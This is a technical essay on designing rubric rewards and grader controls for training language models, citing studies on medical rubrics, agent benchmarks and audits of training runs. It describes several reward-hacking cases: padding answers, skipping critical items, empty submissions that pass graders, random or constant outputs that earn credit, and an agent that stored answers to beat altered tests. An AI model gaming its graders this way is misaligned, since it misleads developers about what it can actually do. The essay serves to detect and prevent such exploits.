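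GRPO ignores a change that only shifts and rescales all the scores for a prompt, but clipping negative totals to 0 can change how replies compare. Suppose a rubric has merits worth 10 points and one fault worth 3. A reply that earns 2 points and commits the fault totals −1, which clipping raises to 0, so it ties with an empty reply. If the rubric instead gives credit for avoided faults, the same reply scores 2/13 (0.15) and the empty one scores 3/13 (0.23), so training would favour the empty reply over the poor attempt.

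### Why a model would skip the critical item

Suppose a model has to interpret a patient's blood tests, and the rubric gives

- 4 points for the right diagnosis,
- 2 points for explaining the abnormal values,
- 2 points for listing warning signs,
- 1 point for recommending a follow-up visit,
- 1 point for plain language.

The model can reliably do everything except the diagnosis, so a reply that leaves it out earns 6 of the 10 points, or 0.60. When the model does attempt a diagnosis, it is right 20% of the time. The attempt also takes up space, so the model now explains the abnormal values properly only half the time. The average score of an attempt is

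(0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.58.

Skipping the diagnosis scores higher on average, so training pushes the model towards skipping it. The push is weak because the gap is only 0.02 and the highest-scoring replies in a group are still those with the right diagnosis. If the model's accuracy rises above 25% before it stops attempting a diagnosis, attempting one will score higher on average than skipping it.

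Other ways of combining the same five verdicts remove the incentive. The table assumes that success on the two uncertain criteria is independent. The last column shows how often a group of eight attempts contains unequal scores, which GRPO needs in order to learn.

| Rule | Skip the diagnosis | Attempt it | Groups with unequal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.58 | 99.9% |
| All five criteria must pass | 0 | 0.10 | 57% |
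| Score is 0 if the diagnosis is missing or wrong | 0 | 0.18 | 83% |
| Score is halved if the diagnosis is missing or wrong | 0.30 | 0.38 | 99.9% |

If all criteria must pass and every reply attempts the diagnosis, 57% of the groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other 43%. If half of the replies skip the diagnosis, only 34% of the groups contain a success. Larger groups help, but not enough for very hard tasks. If an attempt passes 1% of the time, a group of eight contains a success 8% of the time, and a group of 64 only 47% of the time.

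The third rule is a gate that gives the reply a score of zero unless it meets the critical criterion. The fourth is a softer gate that, in this example, works just as well at making the attempt worthwhile. Multiplying the score by any number below 0.9 when the diagnosis is missing or wrong would be enough. A harder task or an attempt that takes more effort would need a smaller multiplier.

### The same criteria combined differently

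*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how the combining rule affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using the same prompts and, in several comparisons, the same criteria. They measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Each result below for a trained model is an average over three runs.

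| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
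| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. The model's answers became about four times as long. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

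Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. At its strongest setting, a penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from paraphrasing an answer. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. Even under ProRubric, the drop was only 2.2 points. The groups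 therefore seem to have helped mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

These results support the claim that adding up separate criteria does harm, with two reservations. First, the experiment changed the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. The judge returned a single verdict for each group of criteria, but for the overall score it rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. A cleaner test would collect one set of verdicts and combine them by several formulas. Second, the judge's errors probably contributed to the collapse. A model from the same family accepted answers on about 45% of the physicians' criteria where a stronger judge rejected them, up from 27.5% before training.

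The other reservation is that the weighted sum is harmful partly because of what the rubric leaves out. In the last row of the table, keeping the sum and adding one criterion, for whether the reply answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9.

The effect also varies by subject. On a common set of four general criteria, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, just recombining the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

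### Answers judged with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal a few months earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models 92% of the time. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

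The same three models gave both sets of judgments, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to assess. Without a rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
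| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or other faults. During training, answers came to meet more of the first kind of criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

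They also propose a way to monitor training without a stronger judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the trainer compares the probabilities the model gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With a weak training judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric scores, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. But the measure tracks success on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until the last checkpoint, whose answers the panel judged unfavorably when it had no rubric.

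### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair standard

The instructions for the comparison without rubrics favoured shorter answers. Judges rated conciseness and had to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long one with several errors. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, not the error rate. An answer with one or two errors got a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. A longer answer with the same error rate therefore gets a lower rating. As the trained model met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims barely changed.

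Counting errors is still reasonable for medical advice, since each false claim could mislead a patient, but a judge asked mainly about completeness might have reached the opposite verdict. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on faults. The judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts without a tie, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher.

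*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the choice of judge can change which model looks better. Two judge models compared answers from the untrained model and the one trained with a weighted sum. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently.

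A verdict without a rubric is therefore a useful second opinion, but it doesn't settle which answer is better. The physicians' criteria are a better standard for judging whether an answer gets the critical decision right, which matters most here, because doctors chose them and the training rubrics didn't include them. A language model still applied those criteria. It agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as the average physician did, scoring 0.62 to their 0.65, but it did worse on complex responses. The evidence of harm is fairly convincing in medicine, where both standards indicate it, but mixed in science.

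### Gating and all-pass scoring

With a gate, easy points in the worked example no longer make up for a missing diagnosis. But someone has to decide which items are critical, and that may depend on the prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a related method by Lv and colleagues, who record which criteria depend on others and withhold credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is unmet. ProRubric avoids this annotation by having a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups, such as assessing danger, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A reply gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group.

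Neither the groups nor ProRubric's rewriting gates the whole score, so a model can still make up for failing one group by scoring well on the others. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's, and still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness. The tests did not include a simple gate on the critical item, so the argument for one relies on the arithmetic.

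Gating also makes the reward depend more on a single verdict. In the worked example, an honest attempt averages 0.18 under the full gate. A reply that mentions a diagnosis vaguely and meets the other four criteria would average more if the judge wrongly accepted the diagnosis over 18% of the time. That mistake adds at most 4 points under the sum, but all 10 under the gate.

All-pass scoring has the opposite weakness, because a single wrong rejection fails a perfect reply. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, wrong rejections made up 3.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on medical criteria. If such errors were independent, a perfect reply graded on 30 criteria would pass all of them at most 38% of the time. Under summed scoring, the same errors would lower its score by only a few points. A reference control would reveal this problem, as well as any rubric that no reply can pass because two of its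 criteria contradict each other.

Asking for one verdict on the whole list keeps errors from accumulating across separate verdicts, but it encourages the judge to give credit when only some items are met. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. A third of them required several things, and the judge gave credit when only some were met. Merging criteria creates more of these multi-part requirements. For a short list of critical items, separate verdicts combined by code seem safer.

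### Judge credit for outputs that fail a hard check

Many rewards combine a judge's score with a programmatic check. Suppose a program earns 0.6 for passing its tests, plus 0.4 times a judge's rating of its code from 0 to 1. A program that fails every test but gets a rating of 0.5 still earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If every program in a group fails, training then reinforces the failing programs that the judge rated highest.

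Withholding the judge's part until the program passes closes this leak, but such groups then teach the model nothing, as with a gate.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version. The paper trains a model to write small software tools, each consisting of a Python function and a description of how to call it. A judge rates each tool from 0 to 1. If the function and the description specify different inputs, the reward halves that rating, and if the code has a syntax error, the judge's part of the reward becomes −0.5. A tool rated 0.8 with mismatched inputs therefore gets 0.4, the same as a consistent tool rated 0.4.

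The judge's credit does not depend on whether the tool works. Another part of the reward runs the tool on 16 test questions and gives a score equal to the share answered correctly. A consistent format earns 0.5, as much as eight correct answers, so a tool that answers no question can still earn both the format reward and the judge's credit. A reply with no code gets 0 on every part, which is better on the judge's part than the penalty for an attempt with a syntax error.

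The published results give no sign that the model exploited either gap, and the judge's credit seems to have helped. Without it, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.8% on unseen reasoning tasks and from 40.4% to 18.3% on a set of hard questions about tables. The two versions tied on a test with images. However, Tam and colleagues did not compare their reward with one that withholds the judge's credit from tools that fail.

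### Dropping criteria at random

Randomly hiding criteria, as Yang and colleagues proposed, also raised scores from the stronger judge. With about half of each rubric hidden, the average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The method adds no judge calls, because the judge can grade the full list as usual before some verdicts are dropped from the reward. The same criteria are hidden for all replies to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

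Hiding criteria helps mostly by preventing a decline late in training. In medicine, the best checkpoint scored 31.2 without hidden criteria and 31.5 with them. A trainer who could stop at the best checkpoint would therefore gain almost nothing from the method, but identifying that checkpoint requires a better judge. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse average late in training than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

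Hiding criteria doesn't remove the incentive to skip the diagnosis. If each criterion has the same chance f of being hidden, the expected difference in points between two replies is multiplied by 1 − f. When f is one half, skipping the diagnosis still scores higher on average, by 0.1 points instead of 0.2. Yang and colleagues derive this result for the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. They suggest that hiding criteria works by adding noise, which is largest when a reply's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and that this noise slows the learning of narrow exploits.

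The same noise could slow the learning of a critical item, since a correct diagnosis also gets its advantage from one heavily weighted criterion. When the rule hides that criterion, a response that skips the diagnosis loses no reward. A trainer who uses random hiding should therefore probably exempt the critical items.

Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that hides similar criteria together, which gave better scores in both subjects at all three model sizes.

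### Repairing the rubric before training

Changing the weights is the easiest fix, and it would succeed in the worked example. If the diagnosis counted for 12 points instead of 4, skipping it would earn 6/18, or 0.33, and attempting it would earn 7.4/18, or 0.41. But the reweighted rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did no better than the original, even though it tripled the weight of the critical criteria, removed all weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests. The remaining easy criteria still earned points separately, and a larger reward for the critical item doesn't help if the model seldom gets it right or can hide it among padding.

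Weighting criteria automatically can be worse. Yang and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which replies in a group differ most. It averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and the training judge gave more credit that the stronger judge rejected. They suggest that the weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

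Adding the missing requirement, a criterion for appropriateness, worked better. It raised the score under every combining rule tested, to 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the single overall score, and coverage did not fall under the weighted sum or ProRubric. Part of this gain comes from training on nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria measure. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. When a stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion, it found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

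ProRubric also uses a language model to rewrite each group of criteria as a short paragraph, resolve contradictions and add a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The rewriting happens once per prompt, before training. The automatic checks cover only structure, confirming that every criterion belongs to one group, so they don't catch medical errors in the new text.

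A trainer can also use the rubric to choose training examples instead of to reward the model. The same researchers fine-tuned the model on published answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. Its appropriateness score rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Selection optimizes much less strongly for the rubric score, because it can only choose among existing answers. However, much of the gain may come from the quality of the published answers, and the fine-tuned models did worse in other areas. The larger, 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on a graduate-level science test, whereas training on rubric rewards had raised its score.

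### When partial credit is worth the risk

The argument for partial credit, as with step-by-step rewards, is that a model can't learn from successes it never has. For example, in the single-group version of ProRubric, all the rewards were identical in about two thirds of groups, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups. Appropriateness was just as high, though, so the sparse reward did less damage in that experiment than the weighted sum.

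A rubric can give partial credit without scoring every item separately. Another version of ProRubric graded each group of criteria from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail. It reached 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, practically the same as the strict version. The better rules all judged related criteria together, so a model couldn't earn credit for the easy ones one at a time.

Partial credit is also safer when the parts are interchangeable. Tam and colleagues base the reward on the share of test questions a tool answers, and they take those questions from the hardest level of each task, so few points are easy to earn. In the blood-test rubric, the parts need different skills, and one part is worth more than all the others combined would be without it.

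For a rubric like that, the softer gate seems the best starting point. Halving the score when the diagnosis is missing or wrong makes the attempt worthwhile and leaves nearly every group with something to learn from. The trainer could then reduce the remaining credit as the model improves, until a reply without the diagnosis earns nothing. The right reduction depends on how often the model succeeds and how many points an attempt loses on the other criteria. A trainer can estimate both by sampling replies before training.

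## Scripted do-nothing and reference agents as a test of the grader

A developer can write the null-response and reference controls as scripts and rerun them whenever the tasks or the grader change. Several benchmarks from 2026 come with such scripts. They are good at exposing graders that give credit for doing nothing, but most do not test partial work.

### Floor agents in Navital Gym

Navital Gym, the set of tasks based on Indian workflows, has a scripted reference agent that submits the right answer to each task and should score 1.00. It also has scripted floor agents that read nothing. One submits an empty answer, one always refuses, and one always gives the most common answer. Bathla requires that floor agents solve at most 25% of the tasks.

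On the 50 payment tasks, the empty agent and the refusing agent solved none, and the majority-answer agent solved two. On the 76 customer-support tasks, a majority-answer agent solved 13%, and a script that took the right actions but always replied in English instead of the customer's language solved none.

These results count a task as solved only if the answer satisfies every rule. Bathla also reports partial credit, the average share of rules satisfied. On the trip-planning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 34.5% but had a partial-credit score of 0.66. Some of the gym's rules are prohibitions, such as not revealing another customer's address, and an empty answer cannot break them. Anyone who trains on partial credit should therefore also run the floor agents on that score.

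The 25% limit does not hold on the public set of 50 tax and invoicing tasks, where a script that reads all the documents but makes two mistakes scores 80%. The script does most of what the tasks require, so its score is not credit for inaction. The score suggests that only about a fifth of the tasks depend on the details the script gets wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42 of the tasks, two more than the script, so a model could make the script's mistakes every time and still score about as well as Haiku. According to the project's notes, the limit holds only on private task sets, for which Bathla gives no scores.

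A scripted reference agent can also pass a task whose prompt leaves out information that other agents need. It doesn't need the prompt, because its author already knows the answer. After Bathla corrected errors in the tasks and graders, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 315 of 321 tasks, up from 264. Some of the corrections added missing information to the prompts, such as the city where a trip starts. A reference agent also uses the format the grader expects, so it could not reveal the unstated rule about nested answers in the payment tasks. On a separate set of 75 payment tasks, 74 of Haiku's answers broke that rule.

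For one set of 40 form-filling tasks, a reviewer solved every task by hand and agreed with the reference agent each time. This is a stronger control because the reviewer worked independently of the script.

### A report on work that never happened

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) turned 16 published biology studies into tasks for agents. The agent gets microscope images and has to submit files such as cell outlines or tables of measurements. An outcome score compares these files with the study's results. A language-model judge gives a separate process score, using a list of yes-or-no criteria about how the agent worked.

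They tested both scores with three scripted submissions:

- An empty folder got an outcome score of 0 on every task. On twelve tasks, the judge found too little evidence to decide any criterion. On the other four it decided at most eight, and marked all but one as failed.
- A folder containing only a report, which described a complete analysis, also got an outcome score of 0. The judge decided no criteria on any task, so the report earned no process score.
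- The studies' own results scored about 1.0 on all 15 tasks that have a file of correct results.

The report is a version of the content-free assurance control, and the judge handled it correctly. But it was more lenient with real submissions, in which a report comes with code and figures. A cell biologist reviewed 20 of these. Of the criteria that the biologist marked as failed and the judge also ruled on, the judge marked 27% as passed. For criteria on the choice and use of tools, that share was half, and Pan and colleagues note that the judge tends to accept the agent's account of its own work. A more demanding control would be to delete the evidence for one step from a real submission and leave the report unchanged.

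The process score also leaves undecided criteria out of the average, so an agent could raise its score by leaving no evidence of its weakest steps. Pan and colleagues limit this problem by ranking agents on the outcome score alone and reporting the share of undecided criteria.

In the sixteenth task, the agent has to measure how far a protein moves into the cell nucleus as a dose increases. The task has no file of correct results. The grader checks only that the measured ratio in the submitted table rises with the dose, that repeated measurements agree, and that treated cells differ significantly from untreated ones. An agent could probably invent a table that passes these checks without opening an image. Submitting a made-up table would expose this weakness, which an empty folder can't do.

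### Breaking a grader on purpose

A set of controls is useful only if a bad grader would fail it. Chen (2026) tested this in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* by putting faults into working graders, namely the τ-bench grader on retail and airline tasks and a small grader written for the experiment.

Chen's suite has eight checks. Five look for unwanted side effects, for example by grading the same conversation twice and comparing the verdicts. The other three use known answers:

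- An agent that does nothing must fail, as must one that gives the required text without changing the database.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An acceptable alternative spelling of the required text must pass.

The faults came in seven classes, including graders that always pass, graders that ignore the database and graders whose verdict depends on the order of the conversations. Combining the 21 variants with the three graders made 63 combinations. In 57 of these, the altered grader behaved measurably differently from the working one, and the suite detected 54 of them. It raised no false alarms on the working graders. All three misses involved the same variant, which hides errors that occur inside the grader. The check for such errors then recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure.

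The do-nothing check was the most useful. Without it, the suite would have missed 15 of the faults it detected, compared with nine without the next most useful check. Removing the reference-solution check would have lost none, because other checks caught the same faults. However, the seven fault classes did not include graders that reject everything, the kind of fault a reference solution reveals best.

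The suite can also detect a real fault in τ-bench. The grader works out the expected end state by running the reference solution on the database, and it doesn't restore the database afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own program, which reads the verdict immediately. Chen's program graded each conversation separately after it ended, when the database already held the reference solution. An agent that only said goodbye therefore passed the database check. Chen then replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 conversations on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points, and the agent with the highest score dropped to third of four.

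Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown faults the suite would find. The method also didn't work on a second benchmark, because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct end state there. On τ-bench, the do-nothing check has to use tasks that require a change.

### An empty object that passed 890 tasks

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. Many of the exploits involved tampering with the grader or reading the answers.

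The newsletter article *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* reports that an agent passed all 890 tasks in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of industrial field work, by sending {}, an empty JSON object. The grader never compared the submission with the correct answer.

This is the clearest case for running a null-response control before publication. As with the GPU kernels, the null response has to be an output the grader can read.

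The Berkeley team recommends that developers test a benchmark with null agents, random agents and agents that try to manipulate the judge, according to a summary of the team's checklist in Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes articles by a language model. The team's leader, Hao Wang, has also released BenchJack, a program that scans benchmarks for exploitable weaknesses.

### Constant and random answers in training runs

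Developers can also look for floor scores while a model is training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 sets of tasks, each with its own grader, and audited the runs every one to three days. As one check, they looked for large clusters of runs with exactly the same score, since these usually come from a constant answer.

In one set of tasks, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level format for programs. Printing "error" for every test program scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best score from an honest attempt. Of 225 runs, 53 ended with exactly 28.74.

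The auditors also inspected the three highest-scoring runs in each set. In one set, which asked for a graphics driver, 93% of the visible tests for compiling small graphics programs expected compilation to fail. The top three drivers scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from always reporting failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues fixed similar floors in 16 sets of tasks. They fixed another category of problem, flawed reward design, in 11 sets, including some where passive play earned as much as active play.

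A cryptography set shows why a control suite needs a random agent too. Programs had to accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones, and the grader multiplied the success rates on the two kinds. A program that always accepts gets 1 × 0 = 0, so it fails as it should. But a program that accepts at random with probability q gets

q(1 − q)

on average, which is 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation, a coin-flipping program scored about 12,200, eight times as much as an honest but incomplete reference program.

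Zarov and colleagues replaced such formulas with ones that correct for chance. For example, Youden's J adds the two success rates and subtracts 1. The random program then gets

q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0

on average, whatever q is. Some groups will still score above zero by luck, so a grader that rounds negative scores up to zero would bring back part of the incentive.

Copying the question can also earn credit. In one set of chemistry problems, the model had to name the ingredients of a reaction from its product. Submitting the product as its own ingredient scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. A control suite for such a grader should include a script that repeats the input.

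Looking for repeated scores is also useful in published results. In one BIABench task, the agent has to compare virus-infected cells at consecutive stages of infection. The correct answer is that the first of three comparisons is not significant, the other two are, and the measured value rises. Significance counts for 0.7 of the score and direction for 0.3. If the three comparisons count equally, an agent that calls all of them significant and gets the direction right scores

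0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.77.

Five of the seven configurations in BIABench's comparison of models averaged exactly 0.77 on this task. The agents may well have analysed the images and all made the same mistake, but a table written without looking at any images could get the same score. Testing the grader only on an empty folder and on the correct results would not reveal this.

### What zero passes in 50 tasks can show

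Suppose a grader accepts empty outputs on a share p of all the tasks that a developer might generate. The chance of seeing no passes in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For Navital Gym's 50 payment tasks, the exact limit is 5.8%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

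This uncertainty applies only to new tasks. If the grader is deterministic, the empty agent will always fail the 50 tasks that the developer tested, so rerunning it on them would add no information. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Navital Gym's payment tasks come in seven kinds, and a fault could affect every task of one kind. In the worst case, the 50 tasks would count as only seven independent trials, which raises the limit to 35%.

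Even with a limit of 5.8%, a grader could reward many empty responses over a large training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language models, describes training on about 25,000 responses per step. If 1% of them were empty and the grader accepted 5.8% of those, about 15 empty responses would earn a reward at each step. This estimate uses the limit, not a measured acceptance rate.

Running the empty agent on every training task is better than running it on a sample, because it removes the sampling uncertainty about how the grader scores that agent's output. This takes little compute when the grader is a program. It is harder to show that a language-model judge never rewards the empty agent, because its verdicts on the same output can vary.

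### A graded test for partial work

Some published tests remove part of a correct solution. The test of ConditionalQA deleted one prediction from a perfect file, and the medical test deleted the content that a criterion required. Chen's suite includes an agent that gives the right text but never changes the database. The procedure proposed below extends these ideas to a whole solution and is not an established standard.

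1. Divide a reference solution into parts according to what the task requires, and decide which part is critical.
2. Make versions that contain 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the parts, in the order in which a model would usually produce them.
3. Make another version that lacks only the critical part.
4. Turn each version into a valid, finished output. A program should still run, and an agent should end its session normally.
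5. Score all six versions with the exact rule that training will use.

Dividing by length would be easier, but the first quarter of an answer may contain only an introduction. The fourth step matters because a program cut off mid-line fails with a syntax error and gets zero, which would hide how the grader scores an incomplete but syntactically valid program.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The reference solution has four parts: it rejects empty lists, sorts the numbers, handles lists of odd length, and handles lists of even length. The score is the share of ten tests that the function passes. One test uses an empty list, six use lists of odd length, and three use lists of even length. Five of the odd-length lists and two of the even-length lists are already sorted.

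| Version of the function | Score |
|---|---|
| 0%: returns nothing | 0 |
| 25%: rejects empty lists | 0.1 |
| 50%: also sorts | 0.1 |
| 75%: also handles odd lengths | 0.7 |
| 100%: also handles even lengths | 1.0 |
| Everything except sorting | 0.8 |

The function that doesn't sort is wrong for most lists, yet it scores higher than one that is right for every list of odd length, because the tests contain too few unsorted lists. The null-response and reference controls both pass, since the null response scores 0 and the reference scores 1. If every test list with more than one number were out of order, the function that doesn't sort would pass few tests.

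Other patterns have other likely causes. The scores in this table are illustrative.

| Score at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Without the critical part | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Only complete work earns credit, so a model learns nothing from tasks it never finishes. |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 0.1 | Progress earns something, but finishing is worth much more. |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.9 | The critical part counts for too little. |
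| 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.5 | The easy opening earns most of the credit. |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.5 | An empty output earns credit, perhaps for avoiding faults. |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.6 | The grader ignores the last part, or the task doesn't need it. |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | The grader rejects some correct work. |

A high score for partial work doesn't always give a model a reason to stop. That also depends on what a failed attempt earns. Let m be the score when the critical part is missing, w the score when it is present but wrong, and p the model's chance of getting it right. If everything else is correct, an attempt averages p + (1 − p)w. When m is above w, leaving the part out scores higher if

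p < (m − w)/(1 − w).

If a missing part and a wrong one both give 0.6, leaving the part out never scores higher than attempting it. If the missing part gives 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5, leaving it out gives a higher expected score when the chance of success is below 20%. If a wrong part makes the whole score zero, that threshold rises to 60%. The tester should therefore add a seventh version, in which the critical part is present but contains a plausible mistake.

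The formula assumes that attempting the critical part doesn't affect the rest of the answer, though it did in the blood-test example. Sampling the model's own answers would measure this effect and give the average score that a partial answer has to beat on each prompt.

Someone still has to check the incomplete versions, because a part that looks critical may be unnecessary, just as deleting code is sometimes the right repair. Different correct solutions can also break down in different ways, so the test is worth repeating with a second reference where one exists.

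### Outputs that only training finds

A model's partial answers won't always look like a reference solution with pieces missing. They can also contain wrong parts, padding and claims of success. Even if each part were either present or absent, a ten-part task would have 1,024 possible answers, and the graded test includes only six of them.

Searching for exploits before training helps catch more of them. Xiaomi's team had a dedicated agent look for ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The team closed the gaps the agent found and reran it until it found no more exploits. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in earlier training.

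The team still audited the runs throughout training, because a model that keeps changing may find an exploit the search missed. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cases of reward hacking stayed below 2% of responses. At 25,000 responses per step, 2% would be 500. The printed examples mostly show agents copying existing solutions from outside the task, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models hand in too little work.

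On many of the coding tasks, a grader checked for exploits during training and set the reward for any it found to zero before the algorithm computed the advantages. This prevents detected exploits from being reinforced, but exploits that the grader misses can still be reinforced.

Zarov and colleagues report that many types of fault were first discovered during training runs, not code review. They also found that blocking one exploit could lead the model to another. In one set of tasks, the model had to write a compiler, and the grader tested it on altered copies of the public test programs so that stored answers wouldn't work, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent stored its answers in a form that ignored both changes, matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. Testing the grader with empty, constant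 or cut-down solutions would not have revealed this weakness.

When an audit finds a new exploit, the developer can add it to the control suite and run it on other graders that might share the fault. The reference agent should run again after every fix, because a stricter grader can reject honest work. Zarov and colleagues had to correct blocked or hidden results in 23 sets of tasks.
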